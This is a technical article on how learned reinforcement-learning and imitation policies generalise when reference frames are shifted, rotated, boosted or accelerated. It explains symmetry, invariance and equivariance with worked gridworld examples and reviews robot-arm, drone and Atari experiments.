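# Generalisation of Learned Policies to Unseen Reference Frames, and What Invariances an Agent Has Learned

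## Policies, reference frames and symmetry

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy recorded demonstrations instead. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy is now usually a neural network.

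The network receives observations as numbers, many of which have meaning only relative to a reference frame. A reference frame is the origin, axes and state of motion that give positions, velocities and actions their values. For example, a cup may be 40 centimetres in front of a robot's base and 10 centimetres to the left of its camera. If the camera moves, the second number changes even though the cup has not moved. A policy that learned to reach for cups with the camera in its first position then receives unfamiliar numbers for the same scene. Whether it still reaches the cup depends on which observations it learned to treat as equivalent. The theory of symmetry describes this kind of equivalence mathematically, as sameness under transformation.

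### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s,a,s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a) that gives the expected reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent cannot observe the state directly. For example, a robot may receive only a camera image, while the state includes the position of every object, even hidden ones. The model then includes an observation function, which maps states to what the agent receives.

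A policy π assigns to each state s and action a the probability π(a|s) of taking a in s. Two functions measure how good it is. V(s), the value of a state, is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there on, with each step's delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. Each function defines the other:

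V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)

Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2007), in *Efficiently Exploiting Symmetries in Real Time Dynamic Programming*, write the pair as a single equation, the Bellman equation. An optimal policy has a V at least as high as any other policy's in every state and takes only actions with the highest Q.

Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time on a five-by-five grid, with coordinates from −2 to 2 and the goal at the centre, (0,0). The move that reaches the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. From (1,0), the move (−1,0) reaches the goal, so its Q is 1. The move (0,1) takes the agent to (1,1), two steps from the goal. The best value there is 0.9, so the Q of moving (0,1) from (1,0) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the agent should move (−1,0) instead.

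Classical reinforcement learning trained and tested a policy on the same decision process. Zero-shot generalisation is harder because the policy faces new conditions with no further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalise it by adding a context, a parameter that stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the number used to generate the level, and researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range. The context can also be a camera angle. Moving the camera then creates a new context, which changes how states map to observations but not how the world behaves. If the agent also issues its actions in the moved frame ("go along the first axis"), the same output causes a different motion, so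 the transition function also changes relative to the policy's outputs.

Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts. They are wary of using it alone because a policy that acts at random, and so performs poorly in both sets of contexts, is likely to have a gap of zero.

### Groups, orbits, and two ways of being symmetric

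A transformation group is a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives another member of the set. The four rotations of a square grid (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group. Adding the four reflections that map the square onto itself gives a group of eight. For a robot working at a table, the natural group is all rotations about the vertical axis, perhaps with reflections. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) use that continuous group in *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models*, as well as coarser groups made of 45- or 90-degree steps.

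The orbit of a state is the set of states the group can map it to. Under the four rotations, the orbit of (1,0) is (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), while the orbit of the centre contains only the centre, because no rotation moves it. The size of an orbit equals the size of the group divided by the number of its members that leave the state in place. Under all eight symmetries of the square, the orbit of (2,1) has eight states, but the orbit of (1,0) has four, because the identity and one reflection leave it in place. The 25 cells of the grid fall into six orbits under these eight symmetries.

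Symmetry interests people who want agents to learn quickly because a learner that treats each orbit as one case has only six cells to master. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, use this merging to bound the number of episodes an agent needs. Their formula for the reduced problem divides the number of states by the orbit size, which is exact only when all orbits are the same size. On the small grid, it gives 25/8, or about three, which is half the true number of six.

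Let f be any function and g any member of the group, and write gx for the result of applying g to x. The function is invariant if f(gx) = f(x), so that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. The g on the right may act differently from the g on the left, since inputs and outputs are different kinds of thing. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) therefore give the two separate symbols in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, and note that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the output transformation does nothing. Their simplest example is CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Reflecting a state flips the sign of all four numbers in it (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity), while reflecting an action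 swaps "push left" and "push right".

A policy can be equivariant in some of its outputs and invariant in others. The robot-arm policy that Wang and colleagues trained takes an overhead image of the workspace and outputs five numbers: the gripper's displacement along x, y and z, its rotation about the vertical, and how far to open it. If the image is rotated by 90 degrees, the x–y part of the correct action should rotate with it, while the other three numbers should stay the same. The transformation matters too. On the grid, moving the agent and goal three cells to the right changes their positions but not the correct move, whereas rotating them changes both. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a policy "is invariant" without naming the group and the part of the output.

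### When a task is symmetric

A task is symmetric under a group when its dynamics and rewards stay the same under joint transformation of states and actions. In symbols, for every g in the group and all states and actions,

P(s,a,s′) = P(gs,ga,gs′)  and  R(s,a) = R(gs,ga).

The first equation requires that the rotated action, taken in the rotated state, lead to the rotated next state with the same probability as in the unrotated case. The second requires that it earn the same reward.

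The grid with the goal at its centre passes. An agent at (1,0) should move (−1,0). A quarter turn anticlockwise sends each point (x,y) to (−y,x), so the agent is now at (0,1), and the rotated move is (0,−1), which again reaches the goal and again earns 1. The right policy is equivariant. An invariant policy would answer (−1,0) at both places, and from (0,1) that leads to (−1,1), farther from the goal than where it started. The optimal V, on the other hand, is invariant: both cells are one step from the goal and worth 1. (The walls have to cooperate as well. On a grid of five cells by seven, a quarter turn would carry some cells off the board.)

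Suppose the goal is in the corner (2,2) and the state still contains only the agent's position. An agent at (2,1) earns a reward of 1 by moving (0,1). The quarter turn changes the agent's position to (−1,2) and its move to (−1,0), so it ends in the wrong corner, (−2,2), and earns 0. The second equation fails, so the rotation is no longer a symmetry of the task.

Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use a grid with the goal in one corner. It is still symmetric about the diagonal through the goal: going east from one cell is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. The example mattered because an earlier method for shrinking decision processes could not reduce this grid, since it merged two states only if each action had an equivalent effect in both. Ravindran and Barto compared pairs of state and action, so east in one cell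 could match north in another. Zinkevich and Balch (2001) also defined symmetries of decision processes, in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran put goals in two opposite corners, which enlarges the group to four symmetries: doing nothing, the half turn, and reflection in either diagonal.

Putting the goal into the state also restores the quarter turn as a symmetry. The rotation then acts on both the agent at (2,1) and the goal at (2,2), moving the agent to (−1,2) and the goal to (−2,2). The rotated move (−1,0) reaches the rotated goal and earns 1. Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*. In their version of Frozen Lake, a game of crossing ice without falling into a hole, the state lists the coordinates of the agent, the goal and all four holes, so all eight symmetries of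 the square hold whatever the layout.

Whether a task is symmetric thus depends on what its designer included in the state. Anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the state can break the symmetry. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, illustrate this with a goal-reaching task whose state includes the agent and the goal but omits an obstacle. The rotated action is still correct from some positions, but from others it runs the agent into the obstacle. They argue that real environments almost never satisfy the two equations everywhere. Van der Pol and colleagues avoided this problem in their grid world, where an agent chases moving prey, by letting the edges wrap around. The observation gives only the prey's position relative to the agent, which is enough because there are no walls.

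Including the goal in the state increases the number of states in the five-by-five grid from 25 agent positions to 625 pairs of agent and goal positions. An agent trained only with the goal at (2,2) has visited at most 25 of these pairs. The definition relates those pairs to their rotated counterparts, but it describes the task and does not guarantee that a network will behave sensibly in states it has never seen.

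### Symmetry of the task, symmetry of the policy

A symmetric task has at least one equivariant optimal policy, but it may have many other optimal policies, and these need not be equivariant. In the earlier example with the goal at the centre, moving left and moving down are equally good for an agent at (1,1). A policy that covers the horizontal distance first, then the vertical, moves left, (−1,0). The quarter turn takes the agent to (−1,1) and the move to (0,−1), so an equivariant policy would move down from (−1,1). The horizontal-first policy moves right instead, so it is not equivariant, though it is optimal because it takes a shortest path from every cell.

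*Reflex* (2026), a paper on mirror symmetry in continuous control, proves that the set of optimal actions must be equivariant. For example, the set is {left, down} at (1,1) and {down, right} at (−1,1), and rotating the first set by a quarter turn gives the second. The policy is also equivariant if the agent picks matching actions from the sets in matching states, or picks uniformly at random from each set. *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the optimal policy itself obeys the symmetry. This is true when each state has a single best action, but an optimal policy need not obey the symmetry when actions tie.

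Ties can cause serious problems when several agents must work together. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a game in which two agents each choose left or right and receive +1 if they match and −1 if they differ.

The game is symmetric because swapping the labels "left" and "right" doesn't change it. Agents that train together settle on one side and score perfectly whichever side it is. But if an agent that settled on left is paired with one trained separately that settled on right, they lose every round. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) calls this failure mutually incompatible symmetry breaking.

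Training experience can also be asymmetric, because the two equations place no condition on where episodes begin. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran started every episode at (0,0), although their task is symmetric under a half turn, which maps that corner to the opposite one. The salamander paper uses conditions that also keep the distribution over states symmetric at every time step. Without them, an agent may see one member of an orbit thousands of times and another never.

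Conversely, equivariance does not prove that a policy is competent, and neither does a small generalisation gap. If the goal is in the corner, the policy "walk to the centre and stay near it" can be perfectly equivariant under rotation but will never reach the goal. A policy that picks all four moves with equal probability is equivariant in every version of the grid. Chang and colleagues show a grid world in which a strictly equivariant policy can fail to learn.

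This raises three separate questions. The first is whether a trained policy still works when the frame changes, which can be measured by the reward it collects. The second is whether building symmetry into the policy from the start helps. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, identified built-in rotation and mirror symmetry as one of four factors that improved an agent's behaviour in states that could never have occurred in training, though in a very simple world. The third is which symmetry, if any, an ordinary policy has learned from its training. Reward alone cannot answer this, because the horizontal-first policy collects full reward at every rotation of the grid but still breaks the symmetry at (1,1).

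## What counts as a change of reference frame

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a cup on a plate, and an engineer wants to know whether its policy depends on the frame used in training. She could run a relabelling test, in which the cup, the plate and the arm stay where they are. She re-expresses their positions in axes turned by 90 degrees, gives the policy the new coordinates, and converts each action back to the original axes before the arm carries it out. She could also run a whole-scene transformation, in which she turns the table by 90 degrees with everything on it, including the arm, and lets the policy act in the usual coordinates. Or she could make a layout change by moving only the cup.

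A layout change is not a change of reference frame. Rotating or translating the axes preserves the distance between any two objects, so it cannot move a cup from 30 centimetres to 35 centimetres from a plate. The two layouts are therefore in different orbits. Equivariance relates only states in the same orbit, so a policy that is equivariant under every rotation and translation may still fail when the cup moves relative to the plate.

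Relabelling and whole-scene transformation are easy to confuse. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, distinguish them using terms from physics. An alias transformation gives the same objects new coordinates, while an alibi transformation moves the objects. Symmetry under relabelling holds by definition, since a protein folds the same way whatever axes a chemist uses to describe it, whereas symmetry under physical rotation is an empirical claim that an experiment could refute. The two are equivalent only if the physical rotation also rotates every relevant vector, including any that nobody has measured. This is often impossible, since an experimenter cannot rotate the direction of the Earth's gravity.

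Villar and colleagues illustrate this with a double pendulum whose parts are joined by springs. Its equations stay correct in any axes, as long as the gravity vector is rewritten in those axes along with everything else. If the pendulum itself is turned, its motion turns with it only when the rotation is about the vertical, because gravity still points down. They also trained networks with built-in symmetry under all rotations to predict the pendulum's motion. One network did not receive the gravity vector but could learn one unknown vector from the data. The vector it learned was within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity, and its predictions were nearly as good as those of a network that received the gravity vector.

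### How the two tests are related

Write π(s) for the action that a policy takes in state s, and g⁻¹ for the transformation that undoes g. In the relabelling test, the world is in state s, the policy receives gs, and the agent executes g⁻¹π(gs). In the whole-scene test, the world starts in gs₀ instead of s₀, and the agent executes the policy's action as given. If sₜ and uₜ are the states of the world in the two tests after t steps, then

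relabelling: sₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(sₜ, g⁻¹π(gsₜ), ·)

whole scene: uₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(uₜ, π(uₜ), ·), with u₀ = gs₀

Suppose that uₜ = gsₜ at some step, as is true at the start. The action in the whole-scene test is then π(gsₜ), which is g applied to the action in the relabelling test. If the task is symmetric, uₜ₊₁ matches gsₜ₊₁ and the rewards are equal, so the same argument applies at every later step. The two trajectories are therefore the same up to g, and the two tests give the same return. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor UAV* (2022) proves the corresponding fact for the continuous flight of a four-rotor drone.

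The converse also holds if the tests agree at every step for every policy and every starting state. For any state and action, some policy takes that action when started in that state, and agreement on its first step means that the two symmetry equations hold for that pair. Agreement for a single policy shows only that the equations hold along the paths that policy takes.

A gap between the two tests therefore measures asymmetry in the world. Measuring asymmetry in the policy requires comparing the relabelled run with an ordinary run from the same start. An equivariant policy has π(gs) = gπ(s), so g⁻¹π(gs) = π(s), and relabelling doesn't change its behaviour, even in a world with no symmetry. If relabelling does change a policy's behaviour, the policy is not equivariant. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the policy is equivariant, as the horizontal-first policy showed.

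The two tests can disagree on the five-by-five grid with its goal in the corner (2,2). A policy that receives only the agent's position, and goes right as far as it can and then up, finds a shortest path from every cell. From (2,1) it reaches the goal in one move. If we relabel the grid by a quarter turn anticlockwise, the agent is still at (2,1), but the policy receives (−1,2) and outputs "right", which is "down" in the original frame. After three moves the agent is in the corner (2,−2), whose relabelled coordinates are (2,2), and it has received no reward.

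Next, suppose the experimenter starts the agent at (−1,2) without relabelling and leaves the goal where it is. The agent reaches the goal by going right three times, for a return of 0.81 at the earlier discount factor of 0.9. This return differs from the 0 in the other test because the goal did not turn with the agent. If the experimenter also moves the goal, to (−2,2), the agent takes the same three steps to the right and ends in the wrong corner, so the two tests agree.

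In practice, we can therefore use the gap to find what a description has left out. Villar and colleagues suggest the same procedure for proteins, which is to place the molecule in several orientations and see whether it folds differently. If it does, the description is missing at least one vector that should have been rotated with the molecule.

### One study that ran both kinds of test

Li, Sun and He (2026), in *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM*, tested both relabelling and layout change. They adapted a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters to control a simulated robot arm by training about 6.2 million parameters on demonstrations of three tabletop tasks.

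The relabelling test used earlier policies that received positions and orientations as numbers, with no camera images. These numbers were rotated by 0, 45 or 90 degrees, and the resulting movements were mapped back to the original frame before the simulator executed them. A policy that received absolute coordinates succeeded in 4 of 10 episodes at 0 degrees and in none at 45 or 90. A policy that received relative coordinates succeeded in 7 of 10 at each angle.

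The relative policy's result follows from algebra. Let T_ee be the pose (position and orientation) of the gripper and T_obj that of the object, each written as a matrix. The object's pose relative to the gripper is T_ee⁻¹T_obj. If a relabelling G multiplies both poses, then

(G T_ee)⁻¹(G T_obj) = T_ee⁻¹G⁻¹G T_obj = T_ee⁻¹T_obj.

The policy receives the same numbers at every angle, so its three equal scores confirm that the code implements the formula. They are not evidence that the policy learned anything about rotation in training. The relative policy always reached, grasped and transported the object, and failed only at the last stage, placing it.

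The success counts for the absolute policy are weak evidence, because even if 0 and 45 degrees were equally hard, all four successes would fall at 0 degrees by chance about once in 23 times. The distances show a clearer difference. The gripper's closest approach to the object averaged 4.7 centimetres at 0 degrees, 10.7 at 45 and 37.1 at 90. A smaller network on absolute coordinates also failed at both nonzero angles, but this adds little evidence because it succeeded in only two of ten episodes without rotation.

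In the layout test, Li and colleagues moved the object 5 or 10 centimetres across the table and left everything else in place. They ran each of four camera-based policies for 20 episodes at each distance. The results table gives successes out of 20 and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the gripper reached the object. The gates in the last two rows control how quickly the network's memory fades.

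| What the policy received besides images | Object not moved | Moved 5 cm | Moved 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object or goal positions | 7 (70%) | 1 (30%) | 0 (10%) |
| Relative positions, as extra input | 12 (80%) | 1 (50%) | 0 (5%) |
| Changes in object and goal pose, fed to the gates | 12 (70%) | 1 (15%) | 0 (10%) |
| The same, but shuffled in time during training | 15 (85%) | 3 (55%) | 0 (5%) |

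Using relative positions did not prevent the second policy from failing. Moving the object changes T_ee⁻¹T_obj, so the algebra that makes relabelling harmless does not apply. The policy would have had to learn from its demonstrations how to act at the new relative position. It may have memorised the layout, but Li and colleagues point out that they cannot distinguish memorisation from other failures of control using the distances they recorded.

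The study cannot show that the same policy is safe under relabelling and fragile under layout change, because the two tests used different policies. The relabelling test covered one task and started from states used in training. The layout test covered two tasks, new starting states and a single training run of each policy. The policy that scored 7 out of 10 at every angle was never tested with the object moved. The comparison also comes from only one simulator and one small model with modest baseline success rates.

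### Frames that move at constant velocity

So far the old and new frames have been at rest relative to each other. Mahony, Kelly and Weiss (2026), in *Galilean Symmetry in Robotics*, set out the larger group of transformations that also covers frames in motion. It is built on inertial frames, which neither rotate nor accelerate. Any frame that moves at constant velocity relative to an inertial frame is inertial too, and Newton's laws take the same form in both. A Galilean transformation combines a rotation Q, a shift in position q, a shift in time δ and a boost b, which adds a constant velocity to everything:

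p′ = Qp + q + tb,  t′ = t + δ,  v′ = Qv + b.

Without rotation or shift, the change of frame is only a boost, so p′ = p + tb and v′ = v + b. Positions in the two frames drift apart by b metres every second, but accelerations and the forces needed to produce them stay the same. A robot arm on a train moving smoothly at 30 metres per second can therefore pour coffee exactly as it would in the station, provided the cup and table are also on the train.

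Whether a boost changes an action depends on what the action means. A force stays the same, but a command such as "move at 2 metres per second" has to change by b if it refers to the fixed ground. If a relabelling test boosts the observations without correcting such commands, even a perfectly equivariant policy would fail.

Because of the drift, a boost also does not quite fit the earlier definition of a symmetry, in which one fixed g transforms both the present state and the next. If g adds b to the velocity and nothing to the position, one time step later the position has shifted too. Welde, Rao and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Leveraging Symmetry to Accelerate Learning of Trajectory Tracking Controllers* by letting the transformation change from one step to the next, as long as the change does not depend on the state or the action. The derivation that links the two tests still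 works if we replace g with gₜ, the transformation at step t.

Rotating frames need more care, because "velocity" can then mean two things. Mahony and colleagues distinguish a point's inertial velocity from its coordinate velocity. The inertial velocity is the point's velocity minus that of the frame's origin, as an inertial observer would measure both. The coordinate velocity is the rate at which the point's coordinates change in the frame. The two differ by a term that depends on how fast the frame turns and how far away the point is:

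coordinate velocity = inertial velocity − Ω × p,

where Ω is the frame's angular velocity. Consider a camera that turns on the spot at one radian per second while a cup stands still two metres away. The cup's inertial velocity is zero, but in the camera's frame its coordinates change at two metres per second. A policy trained on one of these velocities and then given the other would receive wrong numbers whenever the robot turned. Even the Earth's rotation matters over long distances. In a frame fixed to the ground, the two velocities of a vehicle 100 kilometres from the origin can differ by about 7 metres per second.

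### The cart and the end of the track

CartPole, the pole-balancing task from the previous section, shows how a boost can stop being a symmetry. Without friction, the accelerations of the cart and the pole depend only on the pole's angle and angular velocity and on the force applied to the cart, not on the cart's position or velocity. On an endless track, a push that steadies the pole on a cart at rest also steadies it on a cart moving at 3 metres per second. The right push is therefore invariant under boosts, and a policy could ignore the cart's velocity and balance the pole just as well.

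Friction changes this, because it depends on the cart's speed relative to the track. A track that ends changes it too. Suppose the episode counts as a failure once the cart is 2.4 metres from the centre. A cart that leaves the centre at a constant 1 metre per second fails after 2.4 seconds, while one at 3 metres per second fails after 0.8 seconds. The faster cart has to brake almost at once, and braking takes time. To slow a cart that is moving right, the agent must first push it further right so that the pole leans left. The right push for a given pole angle can therefore depend on the cart's speed. A policy that ignored the cart's velocity would keep the pole upright until the cart ran off the end.

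In this example, only the cart and pole gained speed. If the track gains the same speed, as it would on a moving train, the boost is a symmetry again and the cart has as much time as before. But the four numbers in the state are defined for a track at rest. Suppose someone walks along the track at 1 metre per second and reports the position of a stationary cart relative to themselves. After three seconds the reported position is −3 metres, past the point of failure, though the cart has not moved. A policy could handle such reports only if it also received the track's position and velocity in the same moving frame.

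Nobody appears to have published a direct test of learned policies under boosts, in which a policy trained in one inertial frame runs with a constant velocity added to everything it observes. The nearest evidence comes from Welde and colleagues, who trained simulated vehicles to follow a moving reference point. Their simplest vehicle is a particle steered by applying forces. If the particle and the reference both gain the same velocity, the difference between them evolves as before, so the task is symmetric under boosts. The average tracking error was 298 centimetres for a policy that received the states of the particle and the reference separately, 10.0 centimetres for one that received their relative position, and 9.8 centimetres for one that also received their relative velocity.

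A policy that receives only relative position and velocity gets the same inputs after a boost, so it is certain to be invariant without a test. It is unknown whether the policies that received the two velocities separately are also invariant, because nothing in their design forces them to respond only to the difference. Welde and colleagues tested every policy on 20 planned paths but did not compare the same path with and without an added velocity. The drop from 10.0 to 9.8 centimetres is small enough to be consistent with no benefit.

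### Acceleration and gravity

In an accelerating frame, Newton's laws need an extra term, which physicists call a fictitious force. If the frame accelerates at a without rotating, every object's measured acceleration changes by −a, as though a force were pulling on it. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* that a passenger car can brake at up to 4.5 metres per second squared. For a robot standing in the car, the fictitious force combines with gravity into an effective gravity about 25 degrees from the vertical. A policy balancing a pole on a cart would have to lean the pole by that angle to keep the cart in place on the car's floor, but a policy trained in a parked car would try to hold the pole upright.

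Unlike a constant added velocity, a constant added rotation changes the dynamics. Welde and colleagues note that some earlier drone controllers received only the difference between the actual and intended angular velocities. This treats an added spin as a symmetry, which is only approximately correct because the equations for a spinning body contain products of its angular velocities.

Shifting a drone's task or turning it about the vertical leaves the task unchanged, but tilting it does not, because gravity does not tilt with it. Welde and colleagues therefore gave the policy the direction of gravity in the drone's own axes, along with the drone's pose relative to the reference. The average position error fell from 66.3 to 28.4 centimetres, although the policy without these changes had struggled to learn at all.

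Mahony and colleagues show that gravity disappears from the equations for the relative motion of two vehicles flying near each other, because it acts equally on both. It does not disappear when one of the frames is fixed to the ground, because the ground holds that frame up against gravity. It also does not cancel when the vehicles are far apart. If they are 100 kilometres apart, the direction of gravity differs between them by about a sixtieth of a radian, and ignoring this causes an error of about 0.15 metres per second squared.

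Experiments suggest that policies trained on still ground transfer badly to accelerating platforms. *STDArm* (2025) took robot-arm policies trained on a fixed base with two imitation-learning methods and ran them on a moving one. The policies had worked satisfactorily on the fixed base, but on the moving base none succeeded at picking up and placing an object, and the best success rate at stacking cylinders was 13.3 per cent. In a delivery task with the arm mounted on a drone, adding a system that compensates for the platform's motion raised success from 13.3 to 40 per cent without changing the original policy. These tests probably mix two difficulties, because a moving base accelerates the arm and also keeps changing where the objects are relative to it.

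The survey by Chang and colleagues finds that most learned policies for walking robots are still trained on stationary ground or treat the platform's motion as random disturbance, which limits how well they generalise to large, structured motion. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) likewise notes that most training adds only sensor noise and pushes to the robot's trunk, and rarely moves the ground. Boston Dynamics' Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, also drifts noticeably when it steps in place on a ship in mild seas, but its control software is proprietary, so the drift is weak evidence about learned policies in particular. Researchers have not settled which frame to use when measuring a robot's tracking error on an accelerating platform. The ground frame is hard for the robot to estimate from on board, while the platform's frame introduces fictitious forces.

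Training a policy on the motion it will face can work well. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) reports that a real drone succeeded in all 51 landings on a platform that replayed a ship's recorded rise and fall over a range of 0.70 metres. In 20 of those landings, the drone used only onboard vision instead of external motion tracking. During training, the value network received the deck's future height but the policy never did, so the policy had to learn when to descend without that information. Because the policy was trained for a heaving deck from the start, the landings are not evidence of transfer from a still frame to a moving one.

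## Agents tested in shifted and rotated coordinates

An experimenter can test an agent in shifted coordinates by sliding the whole picture of an Atari game sideways, which doesn't change the game itself. "Left" on the joystick still means left, so the actions need no conversion. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) ran this test on trained agents in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. Agents that received pixels or absolute coordinates lost between 44 and 88 per cent of their score, while those that received relative positions lost almost nothing.

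### Coordinates relative to an anchor

The agents that withstood the shift received every object's position and velocity relative to one chosen object, the anchor. In the Atari games the anchor was the player's own figure, such as the paddle in Pong. Let pᵢ and vᵢ be the position and velocity of object i, let pₐ and vₐ be those of the anchor, and let Q be the rotation that describes the anchor's heading. The agent receives each object's type together with

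relative position = Qᵀ(pᵢ − pₐ),  relative velocity = Qᵀ(vᵢ − vₐ),

where Qᵀ undoes the rotation Q.

Suppose a change of frame rotates everything by G and shifts it by b. Each position p becomes Gp + b, each velocity v becomes Gv, and the anchor's heading becomes GQ. The new relative position is

(GQ)ᵀ[(Gpᵢ + b) − (Gpₐ + b)] = QᵀGᵀG(pᵢ − pₐ) = Qᵀ(pᵢ − pₐ),

which is the old one. The same cancellation protected the gripper-relative poses in the robot-arm study by Li and colleagues, and it works for the velocities too. Any policy that acts on these numbers is therefore invariant, whatever its weights. If its actions refer to the axes of the world, the designer must rotate them back by Q, and the complete policy is then equivariant.

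In Atari games the player's figure has no meaningful heading, so Derstroff and colleagues left out the rotation and only subtracted the figure's position. Their Atari experiments therefore test only translation.

### What a shifted picture costs

Derstroff and colleagues trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games. They trained each kind five times per game, using a different random seed and 40 million frames for each run. One agent was a convolutional network that received the screen's pixels. The other four received lists of objects, with positions read from the console's memory. Two of these were transformers, networks that compare each object with every other, and two were multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that take all the objects as one long list. One agent of each pair received absolute coordinates and the other relative ones.

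No agent saw shifted images in training. To test them, the experimenters trimmed a random part of the screen's empty border, which moved the game within the image without cutting any of it off. For the agents that received objects, they added the same offset to every coordinate. Three games fill the whole screen and have no border to trim, so the test used the other ten. The table shows the share of its normal score that each agent lost, measured from the lowest possible score. The last column covers a second test, on altered versions of ten games.

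| Agent | Input | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Transformer | Absolute coordinates | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer | Relative coordinates | about 1% | 4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Absolute coordinates | 44% | 62% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Relative coordinates | 5% | 7% |

The relative agents received identical inputs before and after the shift, so their small losses are chance variation between episodes. The main finding is in the other three rows, because the design of those agents did not determine the result in advance. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a small shift of the court reduced the pixel network's score from 17 to −19 and that of the transformer on absolute coordinates from 18 to −15. The court had never moved in training, so nothing had penalised these agents for relying on its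 position.

The drop in score varied between games. The pixel network kept about two thirds of its score in Gopher, but its score in Breakout fell from 205 to 9.

The altered games come from HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. One adds gravity to Breakout, one hides the opponent in Pong, and one stops all the cars in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. The ten variants test robustness to new rules and layouts, since none of them simply shifts the picture. The pixel network lost only 7 per cent on these variants, against 88 per cent under the shift, so an agent can cope with a changed game and still fail when the original game is moved by a few pixels.

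Relative coordinates also helped in the altered games, but the average of 4 per cent does not reflect a large failure in Ms Pac-Man, because it is an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On the game's second level, the score of the transformer with relative coordinates fell from 2,449 points to 214, and that of the perceptron with relative coordinates fell from 3,643 to 241. The second level has a new maze, and invariance to shifts does not protect an agent against a change of layout.

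### Why convolution does not make a policy invariant

Convolution alone doesn't make a policy invariant to translation, so the pixel network's result is less odd than it may seem. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the picture and records how strongly it responds at each place. If an object moves three pixels to the right, its pattern of responses does too, at least away from the edges, so the layer is equivariant. The policy should be invariant, because the correct joystick command doesn't change when the entire picture moves. The later layers have to turn equivariant responses into an invariant action, and they often don't.

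If an image is a strip of six cells and a filter responds only to the player's figure, the responses are (0,1,0,0,0,0) when the figure is in cell 2 and (0,0,1,0,0,0) when it is in cell 3. Many game-playing networks then flatten the responses into a list and feed it to a linear layer, which has a separate weight for each cell, w₁ to w₆. The output is w₂ in the first case and w₃ in the second, and these are equal only if training happens to make them equal.

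Global average pooling avoids this by replacing all six responses with their mean, which is 1/6 in both cases. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) applied this pooling to Impala-CNN, a network that researchers often use for video games. In its basic version, the linear layer after the flattening holds about 84 per cent of the network's 626,256 weights. To measure sensitivity to translation, they moved the characters in the game Bigfish by various numbers of pixels and recorded how much the action probabilities changed. The change was substantial in the original network and smaller in the pooled one.

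Trumpp and colleagues kept the background still while the characters moved, so they tested a change of layout rather than a shift of the whole picture. They did not measure how much a shift lowers the score. The largest pooled network had 35 per cent fewer weights than the original design and scored 17 per cent higher on new levels. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the player. They suggest that lower sensitivity to translation may be central to the improvement, but pooling also removes most of the weights in one large layer, which could account for some of the gain.

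Even a pooled network is not exactly invariant to shifts. Most convolutional networks shrink the picture as they process it, for example by keeping only the larger response from each pair of neighbouring cells. Suppose cells 3 and 4 of the strip both respond. The pairs (1,2), (3,4) and (5,6) then give (0,1,0), with a mean of 1/3. If everything moves one cell to the right, cells 4 and 5 respond and the pairs give (0,1,1), which doubles the network's output to a mean of 2/3.

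The edges of the picture cause further problems. A filter centred on an edge cell extends beyond the picture, and designers usually fill the missing part with zeros. This "zero padding" produces responses near the edge that do not occur in the middle. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) showed that later convolutional layers can use these responses to determine an object's absolute location. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared several kinds of padding and found that zeros give the network more information about position than reflecting, repeating or wrapping the picture does. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that averaging over places does not remove this information, because the network encodes position in which of its filters respond, and averaging keeps each filter's response separate.

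Derstroff and colleagues did not investigate which of these effects ruined their pixel network's score. Shifting the picture would cause all of them, because it changes which weights are applied to each object, how objects fall into the pairs, and how far they are from the edge.

### Invariance does not explain the gain

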